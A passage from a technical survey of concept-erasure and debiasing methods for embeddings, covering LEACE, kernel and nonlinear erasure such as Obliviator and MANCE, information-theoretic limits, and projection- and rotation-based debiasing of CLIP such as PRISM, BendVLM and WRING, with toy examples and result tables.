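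*LEACE* names causal studies of a model's behaviour as a use of erasure, alongside fairness. In these studies the model has to stay fixed, and protecting the task label can hide the effect under study. Suppose a classifier in the four-group example uses only the second coordinate, the background. LEACE sets this coordinate to zero in every picture, so the classifier can only guess, which correctly reveals its dependence on the background. SPLINCE instead sets the coordinate to 0.375 or 1.5 for waterbirds and to the corresponding negative values for landbirds. The classifier's accuracy then rises from 80% to 100%, and an experimenter could conclude that it never needed the background.

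SPLINCE suits a narrower experiment, in which researchers want to remove one property and keep a related one. Holstege and colleagues give the example of removing gender bias from a language model while preserving grammatical gender. LEACE can mislead in the opposite direction because it also moves the first coordinate of waterbirds from 1 to 0.4 or 1.6. With noisy data, a classifier that uses only the bird, and not the background, would then make more mistakes on waterbirds on water.

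## What nonlinear classifiers can still recover

After LEACE, the four groups in the toy version of Waterbirds lie on a line in this order:

| Position | −1.6 | −0.4 | 0.4 | 1.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bird | landbird | landbird | waterbird | waterbird |
| Background | water | land | water | land |

These embeddings are linearly guarded, but the backgrounds alternate, so thresholds at −1, 0 and 1 recover them perfectly. A neural network with a few ReLU units can learn these thresholds.

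Nonlinear classifiers can also recover erased information from real embeddings. Iskander, Radinsky and Belinkov (2023), in *Shielded Representations*, erased gender from GloVe word embeddings and then trained new classifiers to predict it. Linear classifiers were right about 55% of the time after INLP and 54% after RLACE, while a nonlinear support vector machine was right 94% and 93% of the time.

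### Erasure in kernel space

One remedy is to add nonlinear functions of the embedding as extra coordinates and then apply linear erasure to the longer vector. Let r be the position in the table. The average of r is zero for both backgrounds, but the average of r³ is −0.77 for water and 0.77 for land, so a linear method given r³ will detect the difference. A kernel is a function that computes dot products between such extended vectors without writing them out, which allows a very large or even infinite number of extra coordinates.

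In *Kernelized Concept Erasure*, Ravfogel, Vargas and colleagues (2022) extended RLACE with a kernel, which can replace the dot products through which RLACE's game between classifier and projection uses embeddings. The exact computation grows with the fourth power of the number of examples, so they approximated the kernel's feature vectors with 1,024 coordinates and projected out one direction. They then trained a small network to turn the original embeddings into new ones that reproduce the effect of this projection.

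The goal was to find one kernel that captures gender completely. Before erasure, classifiers with every kernel tested predicted gender from GloVe embeddings with more than 99% accuracy. After erasure with a polynomial kernel, a classifier with the same kernel and settings was 59% accurate on average. A classifier with a polynomial kernel but different settings was still 98% accurate, and a network with one hidden layer was 97% accurate whichever kernel was used for erasure. Combining several kernels didn't help.

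The toy example suggests two reasons. First, different kernels supply different coordinates. Because r² averages 0.64 for both backgrounds, erasure with a kernel that supplies only r and r² would find nothing to remove, but a classifier with access to r³ could identify every background from the sign of r − r³. Second, even with the right kernel, projecting r³ out of the pair (r, r³) leaves r, and a second classifier can compute r³ from it again. Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026) point out in *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure* that linear erasure in a kernel's space protects only against linear classifiers in that space.

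In *LEACE*, Belrose and colleagues conjecture that, without detailed knowledge of how the data arose, no feasible edit can stop every nonlinear classifier from recovering a property and leave the rest of the embedding intact. They suspect that erasing a property is at least as hard as extracting it, and in the worst case an embedding could contain the property in encrypted form. Someone without the key couldn't read the encrypted property either, so despite this worst-case argument, it may still be possible to hide gender in ordinary embeddings from the classifiers people actually train.

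### IGBP

Iskander and colleagues dropped fixed kernels and used a neural network as the probe. Their method, iterative gradient-based projection (IGBP), trains a probe f whose output is positive for one value of the attribute and negative for the other. It then moves each embedding towards the probe's decision boundary, where f is zero:

x − f(x)∇f(x) / ‖∇f(x)‖²

The gradient ∇f(x) is the direction in which the probe's output rises fastest. With a linear probe, this step is the projection used in INLP, but with a nonlinear one, different embeddings move in different directions. IGBP then trains a new probe on the edited embeddings and repeats the process.

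Suppose the probe in the toy example outputs r between −0.5 and 0.5, 1 − r above that range and −1 − r below it. The output is positive for both water groups and negative for both land groups. One step moves the two common groups to 0, waterbirds on land to 1 and landbirds on water to −1. The old probe now outputs zero for every picture, but a new one can still identify the background in the rare groups. The edit also merged the common groups, so for 80% of pictures the position no longer gives any information about the bird.

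IGBP offers no guarantee beyond the probes it has trained, but it was a large improvement. On GloVe, the nonlinear support vector machine's accuracy on gender fell to 69.9%, even though IGBP had trained a different kind of classifier as its probe. On frozen BERT embeddings, a new neural probe's accuracy on the attribute fell from 99.3% to 69.7%, while task accuracy fell only from 79.9% to 78.8%.

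### Obliviator

Akbari and colleagues minimise a measure of statistical dependence instead of defeating one probe after another. The measure is the Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC). For n inputs, its estimate is

HSIC = trace(KHLH) / n²

K is a table of kernel similarities between embeddings, L is the same for attribute values, and H subtracts the means. HSIC is large when inputs with similar embeddings tend to share the attribute. With a suitable kernel, such as the Gaussian, its true value is zero only if the embedding and the attribute are independent, in which case no classifier can predict the attribute from the embedding better than guessing.

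Obliviator trains an encoder, a small network that turns each embedding into a new one, to lower the HSIC between its output and the attribute. The objective also rewards the output's dependence on the original embedding, the previous round's embedding and, if available, the task labels. Unlike the earlier kernel methods, Obliviator applies the kernel to the encoder's output, so the attribute has to stay hidden after a further nonlinear transformation.

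A second step looks for functions of the output that covary strongly with the information to be kept and not at all with the attribute. These functions become the coordinates for the next round. Akbari and colleagues work gradually because optimising the competing goals at the same time is likely to give a poor solution.

Obliviator was tested on BERT embeddings of Bias in Bios and of two sets of tweets with race as the attribute. Leakage was measured by the accuracy of the best of several nonlinear probes. Obliviator brought that accuracy close to chance on all three datasets, while the best competing method left it 8 to 14 percentage points above chance, depending on the dataset and on whether BERT had received further training on the task. Using task labels during erasure preserved more task accuracy, especially in the last rounds.

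HSIC's guarantee applies to its true value, but Obliviator minimises an estimate from a sample and may not reach the minimum. Obliviator's output can also have a different number of dimensions from its input. When it does, users can still train a new classifier on the edited vectors, but they can't put those vectors back into the original network.

### MANCE

Steps that follow a probe's gradient can move an embedding to a point that no real input would produce. *MANCE* (Avitan, Goldberg and Elazar, 2026) proposes that real embeddings lie near a curved surface with far fewer dimensions than the full space, and that an edit does less damage if it stays on this surface.

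MANCE trains a neural probe for the attribute and computes its gradient at each embedding. It finds the nearest unedited embeddings and uses their principal components to estimate the directions along the surface at that point. It keeps only the part of the gradient along these directions, giving more weight to those in which the neighbours vary most. Then it removes some of the embedding's component along the resulting direction, moving the embedding by at most a set fraction of the average distance to its neighbours. MANCE++ first applies LEACE and a projection that removes two directions in which the groups' covariances differ.

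Avitan and colleagues compared methods on three attributes (gender, sycophancy and safety) in 13 language models, for a total of 39 settings. After each edit, they trained a new neural probe to predict the attribute, and they limited how far accuracy on another property, such as profession, could fall. The table shows how many percentage points above chance the probe scored, averaged over the settings in which each method stayed within the limit.

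| Method | Limit of 1 point | Limit of 5 points | Settings at chance (5 points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LEACE | 18.3 | 18.6 | 5 of 39 |
| INLP | 14.1 | 13.7 | 8 of 39 |
| IGBP | 9.5 | 9.4 | 4 of 38 |
| Obliviator | 4.3 | 4.0 | 13 of 39 |
| MANCE++ without the surface constraint | 5.7 | 10.0 | 11 of 32 |
| MANCE++ | 1.6 | 0.0 | 34 of 38 |

The difference was clearest for removing gender while preserving profession. With a limit of 5 points, MANCE++ reached chance in 12 of the 13 models and Obliviator in none.

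The size of this lead is uncertain. *MANCE* gives inconsistent figures for how often Obliviator stayed within the 1-point limit, 13 settings in one comparison and all 39 in another. Avitan and colleagues also chose the best round of each iterative method by its test results, which makes these methods look somewhat better than they would on new data. The version without the surface constraint also lacks the cap on how far each embedding can move, so the comparison doesn't show which of the two helps. The results come from one kind of probe, as Avitan and colleagues acknowledge, and don't guarantee that the attribute is unrecoverable.

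### What independence costs

The conflict between hiding an attribute and keeping a task label that depends on it applies to nonlinear methods too, and the four-group example shows its size. Suppose that a classifier's predictions are independent of the background, so it predicts "waterbird" for the same share q of pictures with water and with land. Waterbirds make up 80% of the water pictures, so at least |0.8 − q| of the predictions there must be wrong. On land, at least |q − 0.2| must be wrong. The two backgrounds are equally common, so the overall error is at least

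(|0.8 − q| + |q − 0.2|) / 2 ≥ 0.3

If the embedding is fully independent of the background, no classifier can name the bird correctly more than 70% of the time. Classifiers can exceed 70% after LEACE only because LEACE doesn't achieve that independence.

The same reasoning gives a check on probes. If a classifier still identifies the bird correctly 95% of the time after an edit, then guessing the background that usually appears with the predicted bird is correct at least 75% of the time. A probe that predicts the background only at chance has missed information that the embeddings still contain. For Bias in Bios, the corresponding check is to guess gender from the predicted profession.

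Basu Roy Chowdhury, Dubey and colleagues (2025), in *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure*, state a limit that doesn't refer to a task. Let X be the original embedding, A the attribute and Z the edited embedding, computed from X alone. The mutual information I(Z;X) is the number of bits that Z reveals about X, and it splits into two parts:

I(Z;X) = I(Z;A) + I(Z;X|A)

Perfect erasure makes the first part zero. The second can't exceed H(X|A), the uncertainty about X that remains once the attribute is known, so

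I(Z;X) ≤ H(X|A)

In the four-group example, the embedding contains 1.72 bits and the background accounts for 1 of them, so at most 0.72 bits can be kept without leaking information about the background. Keeping x bits more than that leaks at least x bits about the background.

Basu Roy Chowdhury and colleagues show how to reach the limit when the attribute groups have the same probabilities in a different order. The example qualifies because each background has one bird in 80% of its pictures and the other in 20%. Their edit would put the two common groups at one point and the two rare groups at another. The result is independent of the background and keeps all 0.72 bits, but half of the pictures at each point show waterbirds, so the points don't help predict the bird. An edit that preserves as much of the embedding as possible can therefore lose the information the task needs. An edit designed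 for the task could still allow the full 70% accuracy, but it would have to place some pictures at random.

If the probabilities don't match, a random mapping can still achieve independence but does not reach the limit. The theory also assumes a finite set of possible embeddings, each of which occurs with only one value of the attribute. To apply it to real embeddings, Basu Roy Chowdhury and colleagues had to estimate probability distributions in hundreds or thousands of dimensions, which is difficult.

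### Reconstructing the embedding from what remains

The method in *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, from October 2026, aims for this limit. An encoder e turns the embedding x into an erased version z, and a decoder d tries to reconstruct x from z and the true attribute c. Training minimises

average of ‖x − d(e(x), c)‖² + λ·HSIC(z, c)

Because the decoder receives the attribute separately, z doesn't need to contain it. If reconstruction is perfect and z is independent of the attribute, then z contains as much information about x as any representation independent of the attribute can. Training on a finite sample may not reach this ideal.

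The theory assumes that the attribute and some other factor independent of it determine x. In the four-group example, that factor is whether the bird matches its background. The ideal z records only this, so a bird classifier using z performs at chance, even though the guarantee holds exactly. The same decoder can also steer, or change the attribute, by decoding z with a different value of c. In this example, changing c from water to land would turn a waterbird on water into a landbird on land.

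On Bias in Bios, where profession and gender are less tightly linked, the method preserved more task accuracy than Obliviator at similar levels of leakage. The approximate figures below come from the same frozen embeddings for both methods. The two Obliviator columns show results without and with profession labels, which the new method doesn't use.

| Encoder | Accuracy on gender | Profession, new method | Profession, Obliviator without labels | Profession, Obliviator with labels |
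|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 56% | 74% | 56% | 61% |
| GPT-2 | 58% | 70% | 56% | 65% |
| DeepSeek 7B | 57% | 76% | 50% | 70% |
| LLaMA 3.2 1B | 63% | 81% | 66% | 74% |

These numbers aren't comparable with those for MANCE, which come from the middle layers of mostly different models and a different probe.

In a steering test, the method changed the last-layer vectors of the language model Qwen2.5-7B from toxic to non-toxic during text generation. The average toxicity score of the text fell from 0.163 to 0.074. Three simpler steering methods reached 0.076 to 0.095 and kept the text about as close to the prompt's topic, so the method was only slightly better than the best of them.

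### KINDER

*KINDER* (Mogharabin, Kaplan and colleagues, 2026) returns to projection in an extended space. It passes each embedding through many random cosine functions, chosen so that dot products between the outputs approximate a Gaussian kernel. It then computes each group's average in this space and projects out the directions in which the averages differ. It can do the same for covariances and higher-order statistics. Later layers use the projected features directly, so the method doesn't have to convert them back into ordinary embeddings.

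KINDER guarantees that the chosen statistics match across groups. This implies full independence only under further assumptions, for example that the statistics determine each group's whole distribution. In its simplest form, KINDER is mean projection in a kernel's space, so a later nonlinear layer may be able to recompute what the projection removed, as with r and r³.

Its main experiments measure fairness and task performance rather than how well a new probe recovers the attribute. The table gives results for BERT embeddings on Bias in Bios, with gaps again measured in percentage points between men and women in the same profession.

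| Edit | Accuracy | Largest gap for any profession | Root-mean-square gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80.9% | 47.3 | 16.2 |
| LEACE | 80.7% | 45.2 | 14.5 |
| Kernelized concept erasure | 79.8% | 49.3 | 16.5 |
| KINDER | 81.9% | 41.5 | 15.2 |

KINDER reduced the largest gap most, but LEACE reduced the root-mean-square gap more. Erasure alone would hardly raise accuracy, so KINDER's one-point accuracy gain probably comes from the extra nonlinear features it gives the classifier. On tweets with race as the attribute, KINDER reduced the root-mean-square gap from 17.5 to 14.1 and lowered accuracy from 80.1% to 79.2%, while LEACE increased the gap to 18.6.

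### When a linear guarantee is enough

If an embedding is independent of an attribute, anything later software computes from it is also independent of that attribute. Linear guardedness is not generally preserved in this way, as Ravfogel and colleagues stress in their work on log-linear guardedness.

A linear guarantee is therefore enough when a single linear layer takes the embedding as input and the software uses its numerical score directly, for example as a risk estimate. It also covers numerical attributes such as age, as long as the concern is whether least-squares regression can predict them. It may not be enough if the software turns scores into decisions or passes the embedding to a deeper network.

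Where linear erasure is enough, it is far faster. Avitan and colleagues needed a few seconds to erase gender with LEACE and about eight minutes with MANCE.

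## Debiasing image-and-text embeddings by projection and rotation

CLIP scores an image against a description by taking the dot product of their unit-length embeddings, with no nonlinear layer afterward. A linear edit can therefore be enough to debias the score, and often only the description's embedding needs editing. But the dot product also reflects everything else in the description, so removing one attribute from a search for "a loyal dog" changes how much the other attributes affect the score.

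### Projecting out biased prompts

CLIP can sort bird photographs by their similarity to "a photo of a waterbird" and "a photo of a landbird", using the two prompt embeddings as the weights of a linear classifier. This is called zero-shot classification because the classifier isn't trained on labelled bird photographs. Chuang, Jampani and colleagues (2023) found in *Debiasing Vision-Language Models via Biased Prompts* that these weights are biased towards backgrounds. The waterbird prompt had a cosine similarity of 0.70 to a prompt about water backgrounds and 0.65 to one about land backgrounds. For the landbird prompt, the figures were 0.66 and 0.75.

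To remove the background, they embed prompts that describe it and make these embeddings the columns of a matrix A. The columns span a subspace, and

P₀ = I − A(AᵀA)⁻¹Aᵀ

projects it out. The inverse in the middle corrects for the columns not being perpendicular to each other. The classifier then uses P₀z in place of each prompt embedding z. The images need no edit, because P₀z has no component in the subspace, so an image's own component there adds nothing to the dot product.

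A few prompts describe a background only roughly, so Chuang and colleagues calibrate the projection with pairs of prompts that should become identical once the attribute is gone. "A photo of a male doctor" and "a photo of a female doctor" are such a pair. Let S be the set of pairs, with embeddings zᵢ and zⱼ. They choose the matrix P that minimises

‖P − P₀‖² + (λ/|S|) Σ ‖Pzᵢ − Pzⱼ‖²

The first term keeps P close to the plain projection, and the second pulls the members of each pair together. The solution is

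P = P₀ (I + (λ/|S|) Σ (zᵢ − zⱼ)(zᵢ − zⱼ)ᵀ)⁻¹

With a single pair whose difference has length ℓ, the inverse divides an embedding's component along that difference by 1 + λℓ² and changes nothing else. If ℓ is 0.5 and λ is 1,000, the value used for classification, this divides the component by 251, which almost removes it.

The table shows their results with a small CLIP model, ResNet-50.

| Edit | Waterbirds, average | Waterbirds, worst group | CelebA, average | CelebA, worst group |
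|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.3% | 39.6% | 82.3% | 75.9% |
| Plain projection | 83.6% | 48.1% | 86.4% | 61.4% |
| Calibrated projection | 78.7% | 74.0% | 84.4% | 82.2% |

Plain projection lowered worst-group accuracy on CelebA by more than 14 points, even though average accuracy rose. Calibration recovered this loss and nearly doubled worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds. With the larger ViT-L/14 model, calibration raised worst-group accuracy from 45.3% to 68.8% on Waterbirds, but only from 72.8% to 76.1% on CelebA. Trager and colleagues started from the same baseline accuracies and reached 64.6% on Waterbirds and 83.9% on CelebA by simply averaging prompts over backgrounds or genders, so neither method is better on both datasets.

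Chuang and colleagues also applied the calibration step, without P₀, to prompts for the image generator Stable Diffusion, without changing the generator itself. They measured gender imbalance on a scale where 0 means equal numbers of men and women and 0.71 means only one gender. For 20 professions not used to fit the matrix, the imbalance fell modestly from 0.47 to 0.37 according to human annotators.

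### What else the prompts contain

Suppose the first coordinate stands for gender and the second for being a doctor. The prompt for a male doctor is at (1, 1) and the prompt for a female doctor is at (−1, 1). These two vectors span the whole plane, so projecting out both deletes "doctor" along with gender.

Lian, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *A Closed-Form Solution for Debiasing Vision-Language Models with Utility Guarantees*, point out that equal similarity to both groups requires less. If p₁ and p₂ are the two group prompts, an edited embedding u is equally similar to them when

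u·p₁ − u·p₂ = u·(p₁ − p₂) = 0

Removing only the difference, here (2, 0), is enough and preserves "doctor". For n groups, there are at most n − 1 independent differences to remove. Shared content in the prompts may partly explain why plain projection did badly on CelebA and why calibration, which uses differences, did better.

Lian and colleagues also remove only part of the attribute component. Their method minimises the larger of two quantities: the length that remains in the attribute subspace, and the drop in cosine similarity to the original embedding. Reducing one increases the other, so the minimum occurs where they are equal. For an embedding with a component of 0.6 in the subspace, full projection followed by rescaling leaves no attribute component and a cosine of 0.8 to the original. Their method leaves a component of 0.13 and a cosine of 0.87. It uses no images or attribute labels,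 but it uses a language model to write several phrasings of each group prompt.

### PRISM

All of these methods require someone to name the attribute first. In *PRISM*, Molahasani, Motamedi and colleagues (2025) use a language model for this. They give it the class names and ask which spurious attributes might go with them, then have it write scene descriptions that combine every class with every attribute. They use the embeddings of these descriptions to learn a linear map, which they apply to both images and prompts.

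The training loss has two parts. For two descriptions of the same class with different attributes, such as a waterbird at sea and a waterbird in a forest, it adds

1 − cosine similarity

which pulls them together. For two descriptions of different classes with the same attribute, it adds

max(0, cosine similarity − m)

which pushes them apart until their similarity falls below the margin m. A simpler version, PRISM-mini, skips the training and projects out the embeddings of the attributes that the language model listed.

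The comparison below uses ViT-L/14. It includes FairerCLIP, a method by Dehdashtian, Wang and Boddeti that trains on images to reduce the embeddings' statistical dependence on the attribute, as measured with kernels.

| Method | Waterbirds, average | Waterbirds, worst group | CelebA, average | CelebA, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 89.3% | 36.4% | 87.6% | 72.8% |
| Calibrated projection | 84.5% | 68.8% | 86.2% | 76.1% |
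| PRISM-mini | 92.6% | 69.5% | 84.4% | 82.6% |
| PRISM | 93.6% | 84.2% | 86.9% | 84.0% |
| FairerCLIP | 85.1% | 78.1% | 88.0% | 86.1% |

PRISM beat FairerCLIP on Waterbirds without using any images for training. Its results on that dataset are only roughly comparable with those of calibrated projection, because the unedited model scored differently in Molahasani and colleagues' experiment than in Chuang and colleagues' experiment. PRISM's lead also depends on the CLIP model. With ResNet-50, Molahasani and colleagues report a worst-group accuracy of 70.2% for PRISM, below the 74.0% for calibrated projection, though PRISM's average accuracy was 13 points higher.

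The choice of language model matters even more. On CelebA, worst-group accuracy was 84.0% with scenes from GPT-4o, 77.9% with o1, 68.3% with a small DeepSeek model and 58.9% with a Llama model. The last two are worse than with no edit. Someone without labelled images could not detect this. The same problem affects settings such as the margin m, because Molahasani and colleagues identify its best value by worst-group accuracy.

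PRISM assumes that CLIP has the same biases in text as in images. Molahasani and colleagues tested this by classifying written descriptions of scenes instead of photographs. Worst-group accuracy was similarly low, at 33.1% for text and 38.3% for images, but the worst group was different. A bias in text is therefore useful evidence of a bias in images, but it doesn't reliably show which group of images will be classified least accurately.

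### BendVLM's correction for each query

A single gender direction may not suit every query, because the difference between "male nurse" and "female nurse" may not match the difference between "baby boy" and "baby girl". *BendVLM* (Gerych, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) therefore computes a new correction for each query. A language model writes male and female versions of the query. The first step then projects out the differences between these versions and the original, along with general prompts for men and women.

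The result still needn't be equally similar to photographs of men and women, because text and image embeddings can vary in different ways. In their example, the query "doctor" was closer to relevant photographs of men by 0.10 before the first step and by 0.05 after it. The second step closes the gap with a reference set of images that carry gender labels. It finds the 100 images of each gender that are most similar to the query and averages them to get μ₁ and μ₂. If z is the query after the first step, the published solution simplifies to

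z − [z·(μ₁ − μ₂) / ‖μ₁ − μ₂‖²] (μ₁ − μ₂)

followed by rescaling to length 1. This is mean projection again, but with the means taken only over images relevant to the query.

Gerych and colleagues searched FairFace using negative words such as "delinquent" and "terrorist". They compared the mix of people in the results with the mix in the whole dataset, using the KL divergence, which is 0 when the two match.

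| CLIP model and attribute | No edit | Plain projection | Calibrated projection | BendVLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16, gender | 0.133 | 0.340 | 0.426 | 0.006 |
| ViT-B/16, race | 0.234 | 0.305 | 0.292 | 0.084 |
| ViT-L/14, gender | 0.094 | 0.033 | 0.041 | 0.006 |
| ViT-L/14, race | 0.223 | 0.197 | 0.209 | 0.069 |

In the smaller model, both kinds of text-based projection made the results more unbalanced than they were without any edit. BendVLM did best throughout, but it had an advantage because its labelled reference images came from the same dataset as the images it searched. It also needs a language model for every query, whereas PRISM needs one only during setup.

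In another experiment, Gerych and colleagues removed gender from queries about hair colour and then measured racial imbalance in the results. Plain projection raised it by 36% on both of their measures, and BendVLM raised it by 38% on one and 25% on the other. When they left out BendVLM's first step and kept only the correction with reference images, racial imbalance did not rise. Making one bias worse by fixing another is known as the Whac-A-Mole dilemma.

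### Coordinates and subspaces

SFID, a 2024 method by Jung, Jang and Wang, edits individual coordinates. It trains a random forest, a classifier that combines many decision trees, to predict the attribute. It then ranks the embedding's coordinates by how much they contribute to the forest's predictions, and replaces each top-ranked coordinate with its average over the inputs the forest classified with low confidence.

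There is little reason to expect an attribute to occupy particular coordinates, because rotating all of CLIP's image and text embeddings together would preserve every dot product while distributing each attribute over different coordinates. *Bias Is a Subspace, Not a Coordinate* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested whether attributes occupy separate coordinates in 512-coordinate embeddings of FairFace. Of the top 100 coordinates for gender, 37 were also in the top 100 for race and 31 in the top 100 for age. Race and age shared 20, about as many as expected by chance, so the evidence for special entanglement is stronger for the pairs that include gender. Still, overwriting 100 coordinates for one attribute clearly damages others. The top coordinates for gender also changed between datasets. FairFace and FACET, another collection of photographs of people, shared only 40 of 100.

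Their alternative, subspace projection debiasing (SPD), finds directions with INLP, projects them out, and adds back the same neutral vector to every embedding. To compute the neutral vector, SPD takes the inputs that a random forest classified with low confidence and averages their components in the removed subspace. The table shows how accurately a new linear probe could predict each attribute after that attribute was removed.

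| Attribute | No edit | SFID, 100 coordinates | SPD, 1 direction | SPD, 5 directions | SPD, 10 directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race (7 groups) | 71.4% | 70.9% | 71.5% | 27.5% | 19.1% |
| Gender (2 groups) | 94.7% | 94.0% | 92.9% | 67.7% | 59.3% |
| Age (9 groups) | 60.2% | 59.6% | 60.2% | 30.0% | 29.6% |

SFID barely changed what a probe could detect, even though it overwrote a fifth of the embedding. Removing five directions worked much better and did little harm to the other attributes. Removing ten did more harm, and when the target was age, a probe's accuracy fell to 30.8% on race and 55.5% on gender. Earlier comparisons of INLP with mean projection showed that the number of rounds INLP needs depends on the method as well as the attribute, so these results don't prove that gender takes up five or ten dimensions.

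SFID did much better in actual use than its probe results suggest. On FACET, Zhao and colleagues measured how differently ViT-B/32 assigned occupations to men and women. The gap fell from 11.6 points to 10.2 with SFID and 9.9 with SPD, and the difference between the two methods was well within the margin of error. In searches of the photo collection Flickr30K, gender skew fell from 0.172 to 0.074 with SFID and 0.070 with SPD.

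INLP also works on finer distinctions than those in FairFace, which treats Indian faces as one group. Mohsin, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *IndicFairFace*, collected photographs from all 36 Indian states and territories and found that searches for "Indian person" favoured photographs from a few of them. INLP, with a control on the strength of the edit, reduced the variance between states in average similarity to the query by about 37%, while retrieval accuracy on other datasets fell by less than 1.5%.

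### How projection amplifies other biases

Gerych, Parent and colleagues (2026), in *Wring Out the Bias*, give a geometric explanation of the Whac-A-Mole dilemma. They define the bias of a query v between two groups, such as Labradors and pit bulls, as the difference in cosine similarity:

bias(v, d₁, d₂) = cos(v, d₁) − cos(v, d₂)

Let P project onto the subspace of the attribute to remove, say the background. The edited query is v − Pv. If d₁ and d₂ are perpendicular to that subspace, then Pv·d₁ = Pv·d₂ = 0, so the edited query has the same dot products with them as before. But it is shorter, and cosine similarity divides by length. Therefore

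bias after = bias before × ‖v‖ / ‖v − Pv‖

The factor is greater than 1 whenever the query has a component in the removed subspace. For a unit-length query with a cosine of 0.6 to the subspace, the remaining length is √(1 − 0.36) = 0.8, so the factor is 1/0.8 = 1.25. At a cosine of 0.2 the factor is 1.02, and at 0.9 it is 2.29.

If the concepts overlap, a second term appears. For unit vectors v, d₁ and d₂,

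bias after = [bias before + Pv·(d₂ − d₁)] / ‖v − Pv‖

The new term is positive if the removed part of the query leaned towards d₂, and negative if it leaned towards d₁. Projection can therefore also reduce the second bias, but only if this term is large enough to outweigh the effect of the division. The compromise by Lian and colleagues also has this problem. In the example with a component of 0.6, it still multiplies similarities to perpendicular concepts by 1.24.

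### What amplification means for a ranking

An image search sorts images by their similarity to one query, so multiplying every similarity by the same amplification factor, such as 1.25, doesn't change their order. The factor matters when software compares a score with a fixed threshold or compares scores from different prompts. In zero-shot classification, for example, projection might shorten one class prompt's embedding to length 0.8 and another's to 0.95. Rescaling then multiplies the first class's scores by 1.25 and the second's by about 1.05, which can change the predicted class.

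Projection can still change a ranking by removing one of the things that determined it. Suppose that a collection contains equal numbers of Labradors and pit bulls, and that half of each breed are indoors. Let b be +1 for indoors and −1 for outdoors, and let r be +1 for Labradors and −1 for pit bulls. If a query scores each picture as

0.6b + 0.3r

the top half of the results consists of all the indoor dogs, with equal numbers of both breeds. After projecting out the background, the score is 0.3r, and the top half contains only Labradors. The query's preference for Labradors hasn't grown, but a stronger preference no longer masks it.

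### WRING

Gerych and colleagues' alternative, weighted rotational debiasing or WRING, replaces the removed part of the query with a neutral vector of the same length:

v′ = v − Pv + ‖Pv‖w

Here w is a unit vector inside the attribute's subspace that is equally similar to every group. To find it, let the columns of A be the unit vectors c₁, …, c_m of the groups, and let **1** be a column of m ones. The vector

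A(AᵀA)⁻¹**1**

is a combination of the columns, so it lies in the subspace. Multiplying it by Aᵀ gives **1**, so its dot product with every group vector is 1. Dividing it by its length gives w. The group vectors must be linearly independent for this to work. Two exactly opposite vectors, for instance, have no such w.

The edited query keeps its length because v − Pv is perpendicular to everything in the subspace, including w. By Pythagoras,

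‖v′‖² = ‖v − Pv‖² + ‖Pv‖² = ‖v‖²

It is also equally similar to each group, because v − Pv contributes nothing to the dot product with cᵢ and ‖Pv‖w contributes the same amount for every i. For a concept perpendicular to the subspace, the dot product and the length stay the same, so the bias is unchanged.

For example, let the three coordinates stand for indoors, outdoors and Labrador, and let the query be (0.6, 0, 0.8). Projecting out the first two coordinates and rescaling gives (0, 0, 1), which raises the similarity to Labradors from 0.8 to 1. For WRING, w is (0.71, 0.71, 0), and the edited query is (0.42, 0.42, 0.8). It is equally similar to indoors and outdoors, and its similarity to Labradors is still 0.8.

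If a concept overlaps with the attribute, WRING changes the bias by

(Pv − ‖Pv‖w)·(d₂ − d₁)

for unit vectors. This can have either sign, but it is small if the query was nearly neutral to begin with, because Pv then already points close to w.

Restoring a projected query's length inside the attribute's own subspace protects other concepts. Unit length alone doesn't protect them, since rescaling the whole projected query also gives it unit length but can amplify those concepts. *GGSS* (2026), which steers generative image-and-text models away from a bias subspace, proves that its edited vectors have unit length, but this doesn't rule out amplification.

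WRING turns each query by its own angle, and all queries with the same remainder v − Pv and the same length end up in the same place. It is therefore not a rotation in the usual sense, which would apply one fixed turn to every vector and preserve all the differences between groups. WRING leaves the image embeddings unchanged, so a probe could still recover the attribute from them.

### Experiments with WRING

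Gerych and colleagues tested WRING on four datasets: FairFace, CelebA, the dog photographs of Spawrious and a set of clothing photographs. They used three CLIP models to search the images for words such as "attractive", "loving" or "primitive". For each search, they compared each group's share of the top results with its share of the dataset and took the largest difference as the imbalance. They removed one concept, such as gender, and measured imbalance in that concept and in another, such as race.

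The group vectors come either from text, as the embeddings of group prompts minus those of neutral prompts, or from images, as the average embeddings of labelled reference images. The table gives the imbalance in the removed concept in percentage points, followed by the percentage change in the other concept's imbalance.

| Edit | ViT-L/14 | ViT-B/32 | ViT-L/14, LAION-2B data |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16.7 | 13.5 | 14.5 |
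| Projection, text | 15.0 (−0.6%) | 16.1 (−0.3%) | 16.2 (+0.6%) |
| Projection, images | 4.8 (+26.7%) | 4.7 (+20.8%) | 4.0 (+5.3%) |
| SFID | 14.6 (+4.8%) | 15.2 (+1.4%) | 13.1 (−0.4%) |
| WRING, text | 15.2 (−0.8%) | 15.8 (+1.0%) | 15.3 (+0.3%) |
| WRING, images | 4.8 (+0.4%) | 4.5 (−1.5%) | 4.4 (+1.6%) |

Directions from text barely reduced the target bias, and in two of the models they increased it. Directions from images cut it by about two-thirds or more, whether Gerych and colleagues used projection or WRING. With image directions, only projection changed bias on the other concept much, and the change varied widely, with standard deviations of 16 to 21 percentage points. The largest effects occurred on CelebA. Removing race from queries about behaviour with ViT-L/14 changed gender imbalance by 20.5 points with projection and 0.5 points with WRING. Removing gender in the same setting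 changed racial imbalance by about half a point with either method. CelebA has no race labels, so these figures rely on CLIP's own predictions of race.

The amplification factor can't explain these results, because imbalance among the top results depends only on the ranking. Nor does the proof for perpendicular concepts predict that WRING will do better. WRING gives each image x the score

(v − Pv)·x + ‖Pv‖(w·x)

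and if w·x is the same for all images, the order is exactly the one that projection produces. In the example with Labradors and pit bulls, WRING would also fill the top half with Labradors.

A more likely explanation is that real images differ in their similarity to w. The average embeddings of men's faces and women's faces both contain what faces have in common. Projecting out both averages removes this shared content along with gender, as Lian and colleagues warned, and WRING restores the shared content. For two groups, w points along c₁ + c₂. If a query has a component of 0.5 along w and 0.1 along the difference c₁ − c₂, projecting out only the difference would leave 0.5 along w, while WRING leaves √(0.25 + 0.01) = 0.51. The two edits would give almost the same ranking. Gerych and colleagues didn't test this simpler edit, but in the BendVLM experiment, removing only the difference between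 average images of men and women did not raise racial imbalance, which fits this explanation.

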